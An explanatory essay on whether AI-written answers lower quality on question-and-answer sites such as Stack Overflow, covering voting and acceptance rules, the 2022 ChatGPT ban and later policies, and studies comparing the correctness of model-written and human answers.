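# Do AI-written answers lower the quality of question-and-answer sites?

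## How do question-and-answer sites judge answers, and why did model-written ones become a dispute?

On question-and-answer sites, people post questions and other users, mostly unpaid, write answers that anyone can read. The best known for computer programming is Stack Overflow, which Jeff Atwood and Joel Spolsky opened to the public in September 2008. By June 2025 it held over 24 million questions and 36 million answers. It is the largest site in the Stack Exchange network, which one company runs on shared software and which also covers mathematics, server administration, English usage, cooking and many other subjects, each on its own site.

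On 30 November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that runs on a large language model (a program that learns to produce text by processing vast amounts of it). Some users began pasting Stack Overflow questions into it and posting the replies as answers. The site's moderators banned the practice on 5 December, and people who run question-and-answer sites have argued since about whether a ban is the right response.

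A model-written answer is one whose text came wholly or mainly from a large language model. A low-effort answer is one posted without testing or checking. The two categories overlap a good deal, but not completely. People posted untested guesses on Stack Overflow for fourteen years before ChatGPT existed, and a careful user can take a model's draft, run the code, fix it and post something that works.

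It is hard to tell whether model-written answers lower a site's quality, because other things changed at about the same time. Many people stopped asking questions on these sites because a chatbot could answer them directly, and the group of people who still wrote answers changed too. Either change could raise or lower the average quality of answers, even on a site without any model-written ones.

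### How an answer travels through Stack Overflow

Suppose a user asks why a Python script runs out of memory when it opens a large file, and someone replies with six lines of code that read the file one line at a time. The site publishes the answer immediately, without requiring anyone's approval. Any checking comes later, from whoever happens to read it.

Readers judge an answer mainly by voting. A user needs 15 reputation points to vote an answer up and 125 to vote one down. An answer's score is its upvotes minus its downvotes, and answers with higher scores appear first by default, according to a Stack Exchange staff post on the ranking system. A user who votes an answer down loses some reputation. *alternate sorting orders* (2009), a Stack Overflow blog post on whether to copy a ranking method from the discussion site Reddit, cites this penalty and a limit of 30 votes per user per day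 as reasons that Stack Overflow had far fewer votes than Reddit, and probably a lower rate of downvotes. So a score of zero is hard to interpret, since it may mean that readers disagreed or that nobody voted.

The asker can also mark one answer as accepted, which tells others that it solved the problem. Stack Exchange's rules for askers allow this from 15 minutes after the question is posted, and the asker can change the choice at any time. The author of the accepted answer earns 15 reputation points and the asker earns 2. Accepting an answer is optional, and Stack Overflow (2008) described the custom as a little informal "thank you".

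For years, Stack Overflow pinned the answer the asker had accepted to the top of the page, whatever its score. Users had asked for an end to this since 2013. In September 2021, Stack Exchange staff announced that Stack Overflow would rank answers strictly by score and invited the other sites to choose for themselves. Mathematics, Physics and Ask Ubuntu dropped the pin, while Super User, Code Review and Puzzling kept it. On the sites that kept it, the asker alone, who may know little about the subject, still picks the answer that every later visitor sees first.

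Acceptance also affects which answers get written. Stack Exchange's guidance suggests waiting a day or two before accepting an answer that is merely good enough, because a question with an accepted answer is less likely to attract further attention. Accepting a mediocre answer early can therefore prevent a better one from being written. This is one form of displacement, which also includes a weak answer taking the rank, attention or reward that a better one would have had.

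Upvotes also give users power over the site, because they earn reputation points that unlock privileges. Each upvote on an answer is worth 10 points. Stack Exchange's *how does reputation work* explains that the total partly reflects a person's expertise and the respect of their peers. At 2,000 points, a Stack Overflow user can edit other people's posts without review and help judge posts in the low-quality queue. At 10,000 the user can see deleted posts, and at 20,000 can vote to delete answers. Someone who collects 200 upvotes for pasted text reaches the 2,000 level without having shown any knowledge of programming. When the moderators of the English Language & Usage site announced their own ban, they objected that upvotes for such text give people credit for things they might know nothing about, which defeats the purpose of the system.

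Then there are the routes by which an answer can disappear. A user who thinks a post needs attention can flag it, which means reporting it to reviewers or moderators. Stack Exchange lists the ways in which deletion can follow:

- Some flags send an answer to the low-quality review queue. If its score is zero or below, four reviewers who recommend deletion are enough on Stack Overflow, and six on other sites.
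- Three users with 20,000 points or more can together delete an answer that scores −1 or lower.
- Four ordinary users who flag a post as spam or abuse can get it deleted, whatever its score.
- A moderator can delete any post alone and at once, and ordinary users cannot vote to bring it back.

Most moderators are volunteers elected by the site's users, and the company's community staff have the same powers. "Deletion" mostly means hiding, since experienced users can still see the post. None of these routes is normally meant for answers that are simply wrong, which users are supposed to vote down. If the six lines of Python are wrong, the main safeguard is a reader who notices the error, has the 125 points needed to vote the answer down, and does so.

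### The ban of 5 December 2022

The moderators announced the ban on Meta Stack Overflow, where users discuss the site itself. VICE's *Stack Overflow Bans ChatGPT For Constantly Giving Wrong Answers* quotes the central passage of the announcement, and The Verge's *AI-generated answers temporarily banned on coding Q&A site Stack Overflow* (2022) covers the rest. The moderators' argument depends on nearly every step in it.

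Stack Overflow's moderators began their argument with errors, judging that "the average rate of getting correct answers from ChatGPT is too low". They gave no figure, and measurements came later. Errors alone would hardly justify a special rule, because Stack Overflow has always received wrong answers and has votes to deal with them.

Chatbots' wrong answers "typically look like they might be good", as the moderators put it. Before ChatGPT, a reader in a hurry could often spot a poor answer by its broken formatting, missing explanation or muddled English. A chatbot's wrong answer usually comes with clean code and a confident explanation of how it works, so readers can judge it only by its content.

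Such answers are also very easy to produce by copying and pasting, and the moderators saw many people post them without the expertise or willingness to check them first. Checking them is slow. By the moderators' account there were thousands, and a reader often needed some knowledge of the subject and a detailed reading to find out that an answer was bad.

From this they concluded that the volume of answers had overwhelmed the volunteers who maintain the site. Suppose pasting an answer takes one minute and checking it takes ten. One person who pastes answers for an hour then creates ten hours of checking. If a human expert instead spends twenty minutes writing an answer that takes ten to check, the reviewers can keep up. The moderators' case depends mostly on this ratio of checking time to posting time, and the error rate matters because it makes the checking necessary.

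Under the resulting rule, moderators would impose sanctions on anyone they believed had used ChatGPT after the announcement, "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable". The rule removes posts because of how they were made, so it also removes correct and helpful answers. The defence is that sparing those answers would require the volunteers to work out which ones were correct, and they could not keep up with that work.

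Users of the Python language's forum had the same debate in a thread called *Community policy on AI-generated answers (e.g. ChatGPT)*. The user who opened it asked whether to ban such answers, as Stack Overflow had, or to treat them case by case like any other unhelpful post. Most who replied favoured a ban. Their reasons were close to those of Stack Overflow's moderators, but they also worried that people and bots could use generated posts to build up a trusted account and then send spam from it. Several doubted that anyone could enforce a ban. A participant who worked at OpenAI thought a ban entirely reasonable but warned against accusing people, because they thought most of the odd-looking code others had shown them as ChatGPT's was not written by it. Another participant admitted to having just made that mistake on Stack Overflow and felt bad about it.

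The main weakness of a rule based on an answer's origin is that moderators have to infer whether a person or a model wrote it. Judging an answer by its content takes expertise, but moderators can point to evidence, such as a line of code that fails.

The claim about errors concerned one chatbot in its first week, and the models of 2026 are far better programmers. The claims about looks and labour don't depend on that chatbot. Jynn Nelson wrote a policy on language models for the main code repository of the programming language Rust, where volunteers review code that others send in. Nelson (2026) explains why the project needed one in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, naming three problems: polish is no longer a sign of effort and understanding, easier writing makes the shortage of reviewers worse, and people who copy mechanically to and from a model waste everyone's time. Nelson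 does not list frequent errors among them. This is one person's account of a software project, not a question-and-answer site, but it suggests that reviewers can still have the same complaint after the code improves.

Stack Overflow intended its ban to be temporary. According to ITPro's *Stack Overflow temporarily bans ChatGPT from platform*, a final policy would follow after discussion with staff and users. The ban was still in force more than three and a half years later, in the version of the policy dated 29 July 2026.

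### One network, many rules

Stack Overflow's ban never covered the other Stack Exchange sites. Each site discussed the matter on its own meta pages, as a participant in the Python forum's *Community policy on AI-generated answers* pointed out. Users soon built an index of these discussions under the question *Is there a list of ChatGPT or other AI-related discussions and policies*. In January 2023 a company employee commented there that the list had been valuable for seeing how opinions varied between sites.

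For a few months in 2023, the company and its moderators were in open conflict over who decides what happens to posts that seem model-written. *Stack Overflow Inc. has decided that ChatGPT answers are allowed*, a post on the meta site of Server Fault, a site for people who run servers and networks, gives the moderators' side. It says that a company policy of May 2023 stopped moderators on every site from acting on a post merely because it seemed model-written, even when a detection tool had flagged it. By 22 June, more than 23% of the network's moderators were on strike, including over 70% of Stack Overflow's own. The strike ended on 2 August, after the two sides agreed that moderators could again remove such posts on strong evidence. Stack Exchange then published an interim policy, which keeps secret the lists of weaker signs that moderators may and may not rely on, because the moderators'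 negotiators asked for this.

In early 2024, Stack Exchange staff made "must be cited" the minimum rule for AI-generated text on every site in the network, though each community could ask for a ban instead. They had planned to let each site choose whether to show a rule, until a user pointed out in a comment that the code of conduct already prohibited posting such text without attribution. Stack Overflow kept its ban and, since January 2024, has shown a reminder of it to people who start typing an answer.

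Server Fault first banned model-written answers and later allowed them with a label. Its early notice, *ChatGPT answers not permitted*, promised to delete such answers and suspend the accounts that posted them. The writer presented it as a starting point that nobody had yet discussed. The site's later help page, *What is this site's policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence tools?*, allows such text if the poster says which parts a tool wrote and which tool it was. The page repeats the familiar concern about plausible mistakes and adds a new reason, that askers may have already tried a chatbot and can use the label to skip the answer.

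A disclosure rule like this creates much less work for moderators than a ban, because honest posters label AI-written answers themselves. It is also weaker, since a wrong answer can stay up if it is properly labeled, and posters who hide their use of AI are as hard to catch as before.

### What "average answer quality" can mean

All sides in this dispute appeal to quality, but the mean quality of a site's answers has no definite meaning until someone says how to grade a single answer. There are four usual ways to do this, and they can produce different grades for the same post.

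Correctness is the measure the 2022 moderators had in mind. Someone runs the code, or an expert compares the answer with the documentation, and records whether it does what the asker wanted. Correctness matters most to a person with a broken program, but it also takes the most work to check. That work swamped the moderators, and it limits anyone who uses this measure to a sample of answers. A simple right-or-wrong grade also treats an answer with one mistyped variable the same as one that would delete the user's files. An answer can be correct but too terse for the asker to use, and one that was correct in 2012 may fail on today's version of the software.

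Every answer has a score that researchers can get for free, but scores are an imperfect measure of quality. They reflect the approval of readers, many of whom never had the problem or ran the code. They also depend on how many people saw the answer, so a dull answer to a common question about sorting lists can get a hundred times the score of a brilliant one about an obscure compiler error. Votes don't expire, so an old answer keeps the points it won when it was still right, while a new one starts from nothing. Researchers have to account for all of this before they use scores to compare the quality of answers from 2022 and 2024.

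Acceptance is useful because the asker had the problem and probably tried the solution. But it is one person's judgement, it is optional, and only one answer per question can have it. Because of this last limit, adding good answers can lower the acceptance rate. If 100 questions have 150 answers and the askers accept 60, the rate is 40%. If the same questions then get 50 more answers, all excellent, the rate falls to 30% unless some of the 40 askers who hadn't accepted an answer now do.

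Finally, readability is how easy the text is to follow, which matters especially to beginners. Researchers can compute it for millions of posts, typically from measures such as sentence and word length. It doesn't measure whether an answer works, and it is what chatbots are best at, so a site's average readability may well improve if the site fills up with fluent but wrong answers.

Old figures show how often the accepted answer is not the highest-scoring one. When Stack Overflow had about 5.4 million questions, Stack Exchange staff counted 3,232,624 with an accepted answer. In 344,600 of those, nearly 11%, another answer scored higher. Many questions have only one answer, so the rate among questions with more than one must have been higher. The overall rate was about 17% on the network's Software Engineering site, which takes broader questions with more room for opinion.

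Part of the gap came from timing. After the staff subtracted the points that the rival answer already had when the accepted one arrived, the count fell from 344,600 to 239,804, so in about 30% of the cases the higher score reflected only a head start. Only 5,656 accepted answers scored both below zero and below another answer, and the staff took such small numbers as a reason to leave the ranking alone for the time being. That was fair, but a count like this can only find bad answers that voters had already recognised as bad. A third of the questions with answers had no accepted answer, so the asker's verdict on those is missing.

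The choice of measure therefore limits what a study can find. *Unraveling the Impact*, a paper on Stack Overflow's ban, compares Stack Overflow with Reddit using difference-in-differences, a method that estimates an effect by comparing the change in an affected group with the change in an unaffected one. The paper examines votes and the language of the posts, which cannot show whether more of the code worked.

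### How the average moves

Suppose a site's quality is measured by the share of its answers that are correct, and someone has graded every answer. The site has 100 human answers, of which 75% are correct. If it adds 25 model-written answers and half of them are correct, the overall share falls to 70%. If 85% of them are correct, it rises to 77%.

If *h* is the share of human answers that are correct, *m* is the share of model-written answers that are correct, and *s* is the model-written share of all answers, then the average share correct is (1 − *s*) × *h* + *s* × *m*. This differs from *h* by *s* × (*m* − *h*). In the example, *s* is one fifth and the gap between the two groups is 25 points, so the average drops by five points. As long as the human answers stay the same, the change in the average depends only on how the model-written answers compare with the human ones on the same site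 and what share of all answers they make up. A model that is wrong half the time can still raise the average on a site where people are wrong more often.

The number of human answers may fall, however. Suppose 20 of them never get written, because the people who would have written them saw that a question already had an answer or got tired of competing with pasted text. Suppose too that these people were good answerers, correct 90% of the time. The site loses 18 of its 75 correct human answers, which leaves 57 correct out of 80. Adding the weaker batch of model-written answers brings the total to 69.5 correct out of 105, or about 66%.

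| Invented case | Human answers | Model-written answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 100, 75% correct | none | 75% |
| Weak batch arrives | 100, 75% correct | 25, 50% correct | 70% |
| Strong batch arrives | 100, 75% correct | 25, 85% correct | 77% |
| Weak batch, 20 good human answers lost | 80, about 71% correct | 25, 50% correct | about 66% |
| Strong batch, 20 good human answers lost | 80, about 71% correct | 25, 85% correct | about 75% |

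The bottom row is surprising because its exact value, 74.5%, is slightly below where the site began, even though its model-written answers are better than the average human answer was. Those answers would have to be correct 87% of the time to make up for the lost experts. So even if a model beats the typical volunteer, someone still has to find out which volunteers, if any, it drives away.

An average can also overstate the harm. When the weak batch arrives and nobody leaves, the share of correct answers falls to 70%, but their number rises from 75 to 87.5. If some of the extra correct answers went to questions that nobody else would have answered, those askers are better off. Readers also mostly read from the top, so if voters reliably pushed the wrong answers to the bottom, the lower share would do little harm.

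The average can also change when nobody writes better or worse than before. Suppose again that a site has 100 answers, this time all written by humans. Sixty answer easy questions, and 54 of those (90%) are correct. The other 40 answer hard questions, and 21 of those (52.5%) are correct. Overall, 75% are correct, as before. Now suppose people take half of the easy questions to a chatbot instead, so the site loses those answers. It still has 27 correct answers out of 30 on easy questions and 21 out of 40 on hard ones. That makes 48 out of 70, or about 69%, a drop of more than six points and larger than the one the weak batch caused.

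Something like this does seem to be under way. In an October 2026 company statement, reprinted in *Stack Overflow: 'Reports of Our Death are Greatly Exaggerated'* (Slashdot, 2026), Stack Overflow reported that 64% of respondents to its annual survey now visit less often for simple questions, and that developers say they ask more advanced ones. The direction is plausible, but these are people's own reports of their habits, published by a company with an interest in looking like the place for hard problems, and they don't show how much the content people post has changed.

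A researcher who only compared the invented site before and after would see the share of correct answers fall from 75% to 69% and might blame model-written answers, even though the site had none. Separating the answers by difficulty shows no decline, since 90% of answers to easy questions are still correct, as are 52.5% of answers to hard ones. Real sites don't label questions by difficulty, so researchers have to rely on substitutes such as the question's topic, its length or the asker's experience. Any part of the shift toward harder questions that these miss will still look like a change in quality.

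## How often are model-written answers wrong?

The effect of model-written answers on a site's average depends largely on *m*, the share of them that are correct. The moderators who banned ChatGPT's answers had no figure for *m*. Kabir, Udo-Imeh and two colleagues at Purdue University later put 517 Stack Overflow questions to ChatGPT and found incorrect information in 52% of its answers (*Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, 2024).

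The study used GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT in 2023, so its figure is out of date. Its method still matters because later studies counted different things, which makes it easy to compare the results wrongly.

### How the Purdue researchers counted errors

The researchers sampled roughly equal numbers of conceptual, how-to and debugging questions, and included questions with very high, middling and very low view counts. About half the questions were posted before ChatGPT's release. For each question, two of the researchers pasted the title, body and tags into a new chat and kept the first reply.

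The researchers then labelled each sentence of the replies, comparing it with the accepted answer and with documentation, tutorials and blog posts. In an early trial, the two labellers agreed poorly, scoring 0.45 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. They rewrote their definitions until they reached 0.83, then split the remaining answers between them, so most of the 517 were each judged by only one person. The labelling took about 216 hours.

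An answer counted as correct only if none of its sentences contained an error. The incorrect answers had four kinds of error, and some had more than one:

- Conceptual errors, in 54% of the incorrect answers, meant that the reply misunderstood the question. One user asked how to use public and private access modifiers (keywords that control which parts of a program can use a piece of code), and ChatGPT explained the benefits of the general design principle behind them.
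- Factual errors, in 36%, were false statements, such as links to pages that don't exist.
- Code errors, in 28%, meant that the example code failed or gave the wrong result.
- Terminology errors, in 12%, were wrong or misused technical terms.

This standard is strict, since one misused term can fail an answer whose solution works. Ignoring terminology errors would lower the error rate by at most about 6 percentage points, from 52% to 46%. Counting only faulty code would lower it to about 15%, but would also pass answers that solve a different problem from the asker's.

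Of the code errors, 48% were logic errors, 39% were errors in using existing functions and libraries, 11% were missing code and 2% were syntax errors. (The paper's results section gives these figures as shares of the errors, but its discussion section later gives the first two as shares of all the code ChatGPT wrote.) A syntax error usually stops a program from running, so anyone who ran the code would notice it. They would probably also notice a call to a function that doesn't exist, but code with faulty logic may run normally and do the wrong thing.

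ChatGPT did better on questions that its training data probably covered well. It was wrong on 45% of the most viewed questions and 58% of the least viewed. It was also wrong on 47% of questions posted before its release and 58% of those posted after. The type of question made almost no difference. The higher error rates matter more for a working site, because questions that still need an answer are usually new and have few views.

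### The programmers who missed the errors

Kabir and colleagues also asked 12 programmers, 11 of them students, to compare ChatGPT's answers with human ones. Each worked through as many of eight questions as they could in 20 minutes. They saw both answers in the same format and weren't told which was ChatGPT's. They could run the code and search the web, but weren't allowed to look up the question on Stack Overflow or ask ChatGPT.

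The participants preferred the human answer about 65% of the time and rated human answers as more correct on average, but they failed to recognise incorrect answers 39% of the time. They correctly guessed which answer came from ChatGPT about 81% of the time, so suspecting that ChatGPT wrote an answer evidently didn't always help them find the mistakes in it.

In the paper, 77% of the ChatGPT answers that participants preferred were incorrect. That figure is high partly because ChatGPT had answered five of the eight questions incorrectly, so about 63% of participants' picks would have been incorrect if they had chosen among its answers at random. The study had only 56 comparisons, so the difference between 63% and 77% could easily be chance. Still, there is no sign that the ChatGPT answers participants preferred were more often correct than the ones they didn't.

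### Studies in which raters preferred the model

Some early studies favoured the model. *An empirical study of ChatGPT-3.5 on question answering and code maintenance* (2023) compared ChatGPT's replies to 130 Stack Overflow questions with the accepted or most popular answers. The researchers preferred ChatGPT's answer to 97 of the questions and the human answer to 33. They thought ChatGPT included more of the relevant information and explained it more clearly, and they judged none of the human or ChatGPT answers "fundamentally wrong".

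This model was from the same generation as the one that made errors in 52% of its answers in the Purdue study. Both results can be true, because an answer that contains a false sentence may still lead the asker to the right fix. The two teams also used different questions.

*Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions Posted to a Public Social Media Forum* (Ayers, Poliak and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT's and doctors' replies to 195 questions from a section of Reddit where verified doctors answer strangers' medical questions. Health professionals judged the replies without knowing who or what had written them, and preferred ChatGPT's in 79% of 585 evaluations, three per question. ChatGPT's replies were about four times as long as the doctors'. The evaluators considered accuracy as part of their overall judgement, but they didn't check it separately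 or look specifically for invented facts.

A preference only ranks two answers. Suppose raters prefer the model's answer on 75 of 100 questions. Every answer could be correct, with the model's easier to read, or half of the model's answers could be wrong without the raters noticing. So a preference rate of 75% is compatible with almost any value of *m*. The rate may predict votes better than correctness, since voters, like raters, often judge an answer only by reading it.

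Researchers who scored correctness separately rated ChatGPT lower. *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* (2023) found that ChatGPT fully addressed 52% of questions, compared with 84% for human answers. The Purdue figure is also 52%, but it counts bad answers. The 2023 study also found factual errors in 27% of ChatGPT's answers. The Purdue percentages imply factual errors in about 19% of all answers, so the two studies are fairly close on this measure.

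### Newer models on hardware questions

*When LLMs Over-Answer* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) compared newer models' answers with human answers to questions about hardware description languages, which engineers use to specify electronic circuits. The researchers took 363 Stack Overflow questions that had accepted answers and gave each to one of four models: GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.1, Qwen3.5 or DeepSeek-V4. Nineteen engineers with one to three years' experience judged the results.

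The engineers found that 51% of the model answers fully covered the main point of the accepted answer, 41% covered it partly and 8% missed it. The 49% that fell short is close to the 52% from 2023, but that similarity alone doesn't show that models made almost no progress in three years.

Hu and colleagues warn against reading their 49% figure as an error rate. A hardware problem can have several valid solutions, so an answer can differ from the accepted one and still work. An answer can also include the accepted solution alongside others that fail. The researchers didn't test the answers with hardware design tools, because many were fragments of code or reasoning that can't run on their own. The true error rate could be well above or below 49%.

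Model answers often include extra solutions. The engineers called 66% of them redundant, usually because they offered several alternatives, compared with 4% of the accepted answers. They found unnecessary background or summaries in 69% of the model answers and 6% of the accepted ones. In a later part of the study, which used a language model to count solutions, GPT-5.4 averaged 5.5 per answer. An asker given five possible fixes has to try them until one works. Under the Purdue rule, that answer would fail if any of the five was wrong, but in the hardware study it would count as full coverage if the accepted fix was among them.

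The engineers still preferred the model's answer for readability on 58% of the questions and the human answer on 35%. They could see which answer came from a model, which may have biased them either way, and a single engineer judged most questions. The accepted answers were also older than the models, so the models may have learned some of them in training and agreed with them more often than they would on new questions.

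### Questions that nobody had answered

One way to avoid the training problem is to use questions without a known answer. In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) selected 500 questions from about three million unanswered ones on 80 Stack Exchange sites. Each had to be at least two years old, with no answers and a good number of views and votes. They also used models to remove questions that looked too easy.

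Because there was no answer key, other models examined each candidate answer first, and people then checked the ones that passed. The best model in the paper, OpenAI's o3-pro, passed the automated check on 15% of the questions. Across all the models tested, at least one answer passed on 144 questions, and people managed to check 91 of those. Only ten of the 91 had a correct answer. A common failure was citing references that don't exist, which the automated check had missed.

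This is an extreme case, because the researchers chose the questions for their difficulty. The models are also from 2025, so the results don't show how well the models of late 2026 would do. The newest model from a major lab on the project's leaderboard, UQ's *About Unsolved Questions*, is GPT-5, which passed the automated check on 17.6% of questions but has no confirmed solution yet. People have checked only some of the answers, so the count of confirmed solutions may be too low.

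But the test does cover questions that have gone unanswered for years. These matter on question-and-answer sites because if someone posts a plausible wrong answer, readers have no better one to compare it with.

Nie and colleagues also tested whether models can judge if an answer is right, using 500 answers to hard exam questions with known solutions. When simply asked whether each answer was correct, Claude 3.7 Sonnet approved about 445 of the 500, going by the published percentages, and only 59 of those were correct. Stricter procedures with several rounds of checking did better, but even with the best of them, only 40% of the approved answers were correct. The models also tended to overrate answers from their own developer's models. Newer models are probably better judges, but a poster who only asks the same chatbot "are you sure?" still hasn't verified the answer.

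### Models that guess and models that decline

Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, measures how often models give a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. It uses a test of factual recall in subjects that include law, health and software engineering. The test has 3,000 questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The firm's *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as the number of incorrect answers divided by the number of questions the model failed to answer correctly. The rate ranges from zero, for a model that declines whenever it can't answer correctly, to 100%, for a model that always guesses.

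Leading models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining when they can't answer correctly. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported hallucination rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol, both at maximum effort, compared with 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its Gemini 4 Argon. These rates differ from error rates because they leave out the questions a model answers correctly. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly and guesses wrong on the rest would have a hallucination rate of 100%.

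Two models show the trade-off. Before GPT-6.2 came out, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Fable 5.1 as the most accurate model and Gemini 4 Carbon as the one with the highest net score, which rewards correct answers and penalises incorrect ones. Assuming that the net score is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect, the published figures give roughly these results for every 100 questions (rounded, so a row may not add up exactly):

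| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Declined or partly answered | Share correct when it gave a full answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68 | 22 | 10 | 76% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59 | 5 | 37 | 93% |

If someone posted every full answer to a site, Fable's would include about nine more correct answers than Carbon's and about 17 more incorrect ones. On a site where people are right 75% of the time, Fable's answers would barely change the site's average accuracy, while Carbon's would raise it.

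Whether the nine correct answers are worth the 17 incorrect ones depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. When a model declines to answer, the poster has nothing to post, and readers can see that the question still needs an answer. A wrong guess can waste the asker's afternoon and a reviewer's time, and it may displace a better answer. The extra correct answers would have to be quite valuable to make up for that, especially when readers can't tell them from the wrong ones.

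Refusals also don't appear on the site. Suppose 100 people use GPT-6.2 Astra and 100 use Gemini 4 Argon, and each person asks a question that their model can't answer correctly. At the measured rates, the first group would post 59 wrong answers and the second would post four, so nearly all the wrong answers readers see would come from the model that guesses more.

These figures come from questions about facts, which are only part of what people ask on Stack Overflow. A chatbot that searches the web could also look up some facts it would otherwise lack. Not everyone could use the cautious models. In late October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) noted that Google was still offering Carbon only to selected users.

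### Does an old error rate apply to new models?

GPT-3.5's 52% error rate was already going out of date when the Purdue paper appeared. Kabir and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 21 of the questions that GPT-3.5 had got wrong, and it answered six correctly. If GPT-4 had fixed the same proportion of all the errors and made no new ones, its error rate would have been about 37%. Twenty-one questions is a very small sample, though, and the researchers didn't check whether GPT-4 got anything wrong that GPT-3.5 had got right.

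Models have improved a great deal since then, so the error rate on those 517 questions would almost certainly be much lower today. It is hard to say how much lower, because the newer tests instead measure agreement with an accepted answer, success on exceptionally hard questions, or recall of facts. Repeating the Purdue study with a current model would help, but the old questions and their accepted answers have been public for years, so the model may have trained on them. A fair repeat would need questions that people asked after the model's training ended.

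A newer model can also score worse than the one it replaces. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol on one of the question-answering tests in its coding index, because it was more likely to leave out key facts. The guessing rates are also hard to compare over time. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the rate had fallen from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. It then changed the question set, partly by removing questions that had become too easy, so the 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in November doesn't prove that OpenAI's models started guessing more again.

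Some errors may also persist because the asker leaves out the part of the program that contains the bug, or asks about a library that changed last week. A good model could look up the new documentation or reply with a request for the missing code, but a poster who pastes in the question once and copies the first reply is unlikely to supply that code.

Better models don't correct answers that are already posted, so a wrong answer pasted in January 2023 is still wrong unless someone has edited or deleted it. The value of *m* for a whole site therefore reflects answers from several generations of models, and the Purdue figure is still relevant to the oldest of those answers.

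### Does a researcher's prompt resemble what people post?

In these studies, researchers choose the questions and the model and grade every answer, whereas people who post on a site make those choices themselves and can discard answers instead of posting them.

Their choice of questions could raise or lower *m*. Someone who wants reputation quickly may look for easy questions, which a model will probably get right, while someone who wants to help with neglected questions may pick ones that no human reader could answer. View counts made only a modest difference in the Purdue study, where any mix of popular and unpopular questions would have given an error rate between 45% and 58%. The very low success rate on the unsolved questions suggests that difficulty can matter far more.

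Error rates also depend on the model. The Purdue researchers tested the free version of ChatGPT because far more people used it than the paid one. Most of the 2026 guessing rates describe leading models at their highest effort settings, which a person in a hurry may not use. The Purdue study graded only first replies, so it may have underestimated how well the same model could help a user who says that a solution didn't work and asks for another.

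Whether people check a model's answers before posting them may matter most. Suppose a model answers half of all questions correctly. If a poster pastes in every answer, 50% of the posts are correct. If the poster instead tests each answer, keeps all the correct ones and discards four out of five wrong ones, 100 questions lead to 50 correct posts and 10 wrong ones, so 83% are correct. That is slightly better than pasting unchecked answers from a much stronger model that is right 80% of the time.

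Careful posters also work more slowly. If the site receives ten unchecked answers from the weaker model for every checked one, only about 53% of its model-written answers will be correct, barely more than if nobody had checked. Laboratory tests can't measure that ratio. To measure *m* directly, researchers would have to sample the answers people posted, work out which ones a model had written, and grade those.

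## Were untested human answers any better?

A site's average depends on *h*, the share of human answers that are correct, as much as on *m*. Researchers had found many faults in Stack Overflow's answers long before ChatGPT, but they rarely graded whole answers as right or wrong. Most ran checking software over large numbers of code snippets and counted the ones that wouldn't compile, broke a rule or contained a security hole. Those counts don't combine into a single value of *h*.

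The studies also combine human answers that people tested with ones they didn't, because a post seldom shows which it is. If testing helps at all, the combined figures overstate the quality of the untested answers, and so make a pasted AI answer look worse against a human guess than it is. This doesn't matter when measuring the effect on a site's average quality, because the site had both kinds of answer.

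### Code that fails when a computer tries it

In *From Query to Usable Code*, Yang, Hussain and Lopes (2016) tested about three million code snippets from accepted answers in four programming languages. They first checked whether each snippet parsed, meaning that it followed the grammar of its language. Of the snippets that parsed, they then tried to compile the C# and Java ones (translate them into a form a machine can run) and to run the JavaScript and Python ones.

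| Language | Snippets | Parsed | Compiled or ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| C# | 810,829 | 16% | 0.12% |
| Java | 914,974 | 4% | 1% |
| JavaScript | 816,227 | 66% | 20% |
| Python | 527,774 | 76% | 26% |

These figures don't measure how often the answers were wrong. Over a third of the Java snippets were single words, and others were fragments for the asker to drop into a longer program. One Python snippet failed because it used a variable called keySet without defining it, but an asker who already had such a variable could have used the code as it stood. Yang and colleagues point out that a snippet that doesn't parse may be more useful than one that runs.

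They also read some of the Python snippets that did run. Of 50 random multi-line snippets, 33 answered the question fully, 12 were correct but incomplete, and five (10%) weren't correct. That error rate is about the closest this research comes to a direct grade for human answers. The sample was small, though, and it was favourable because the askers had accepted all of these answers and the code ran.

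Meldrum, Licorish and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Stack Overflow Code Quality*, collected 151,954 Java snippets from 2014 to 2016, including some from answers that askers hadn't accepted. A third of the snippets parsed, and 73% of those broke at least one rule in a standard checking program. Most violations were untidiness. Code style was the largest category, and only 0.4% were in the class that the program labels "change absolutely required". The accepted answers were no better than the rest.

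Code can also run but use a library wrongly. For *Are Code Examples on an Online Q&A Forum Reliable?*, Zhang, Upadhyaya and colleagues (2018) built a program that learned the usual ways of calling Java libraries from more than 380,000 projects, then searched 217,818 Stack Overflow posts for code that departed from them. It found potential violations in 31% of the posts. A typical one might open a file and never close it, which does no harm in a quick trial but can eventually crash a program that runs for weeks.

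The word "potential" matters because someone writing a short example may leave out the error handling on purpose. Still, posts that askers had accepted or readers had voted up weren't necessarily more reliable, perhaps because the people judging them only tried the code once or only read it.

This 31% shouldn't be compared with the 52% of ChatGPT answers that the Purdue researchers found incorrect. They read every sentence, and they judged correctness partly against the accepted human answer, so they had little chance of finding that answer wrong. *Are We Ready to Embrace Generative AI for Software Q&A?* offers a fairer comparison because it scored both kinds of answer, and the human answers did much better than ChatGPT's answers from 2023.

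### Code that works but isn't safe

Human answers did much worse on security. In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?*, Fischer, Böttinger and colleagues (2017) searched posts about Android for code that used security functions. Two reviewers labelled the 1,360 snippets that came from answers, and a third settled disagreements. They called a snippet insecure only if it was definitely vulnerable, and 420 (31%) were. The share rises to 41% without the 342 snippets that turned out to have nothing to do with security.

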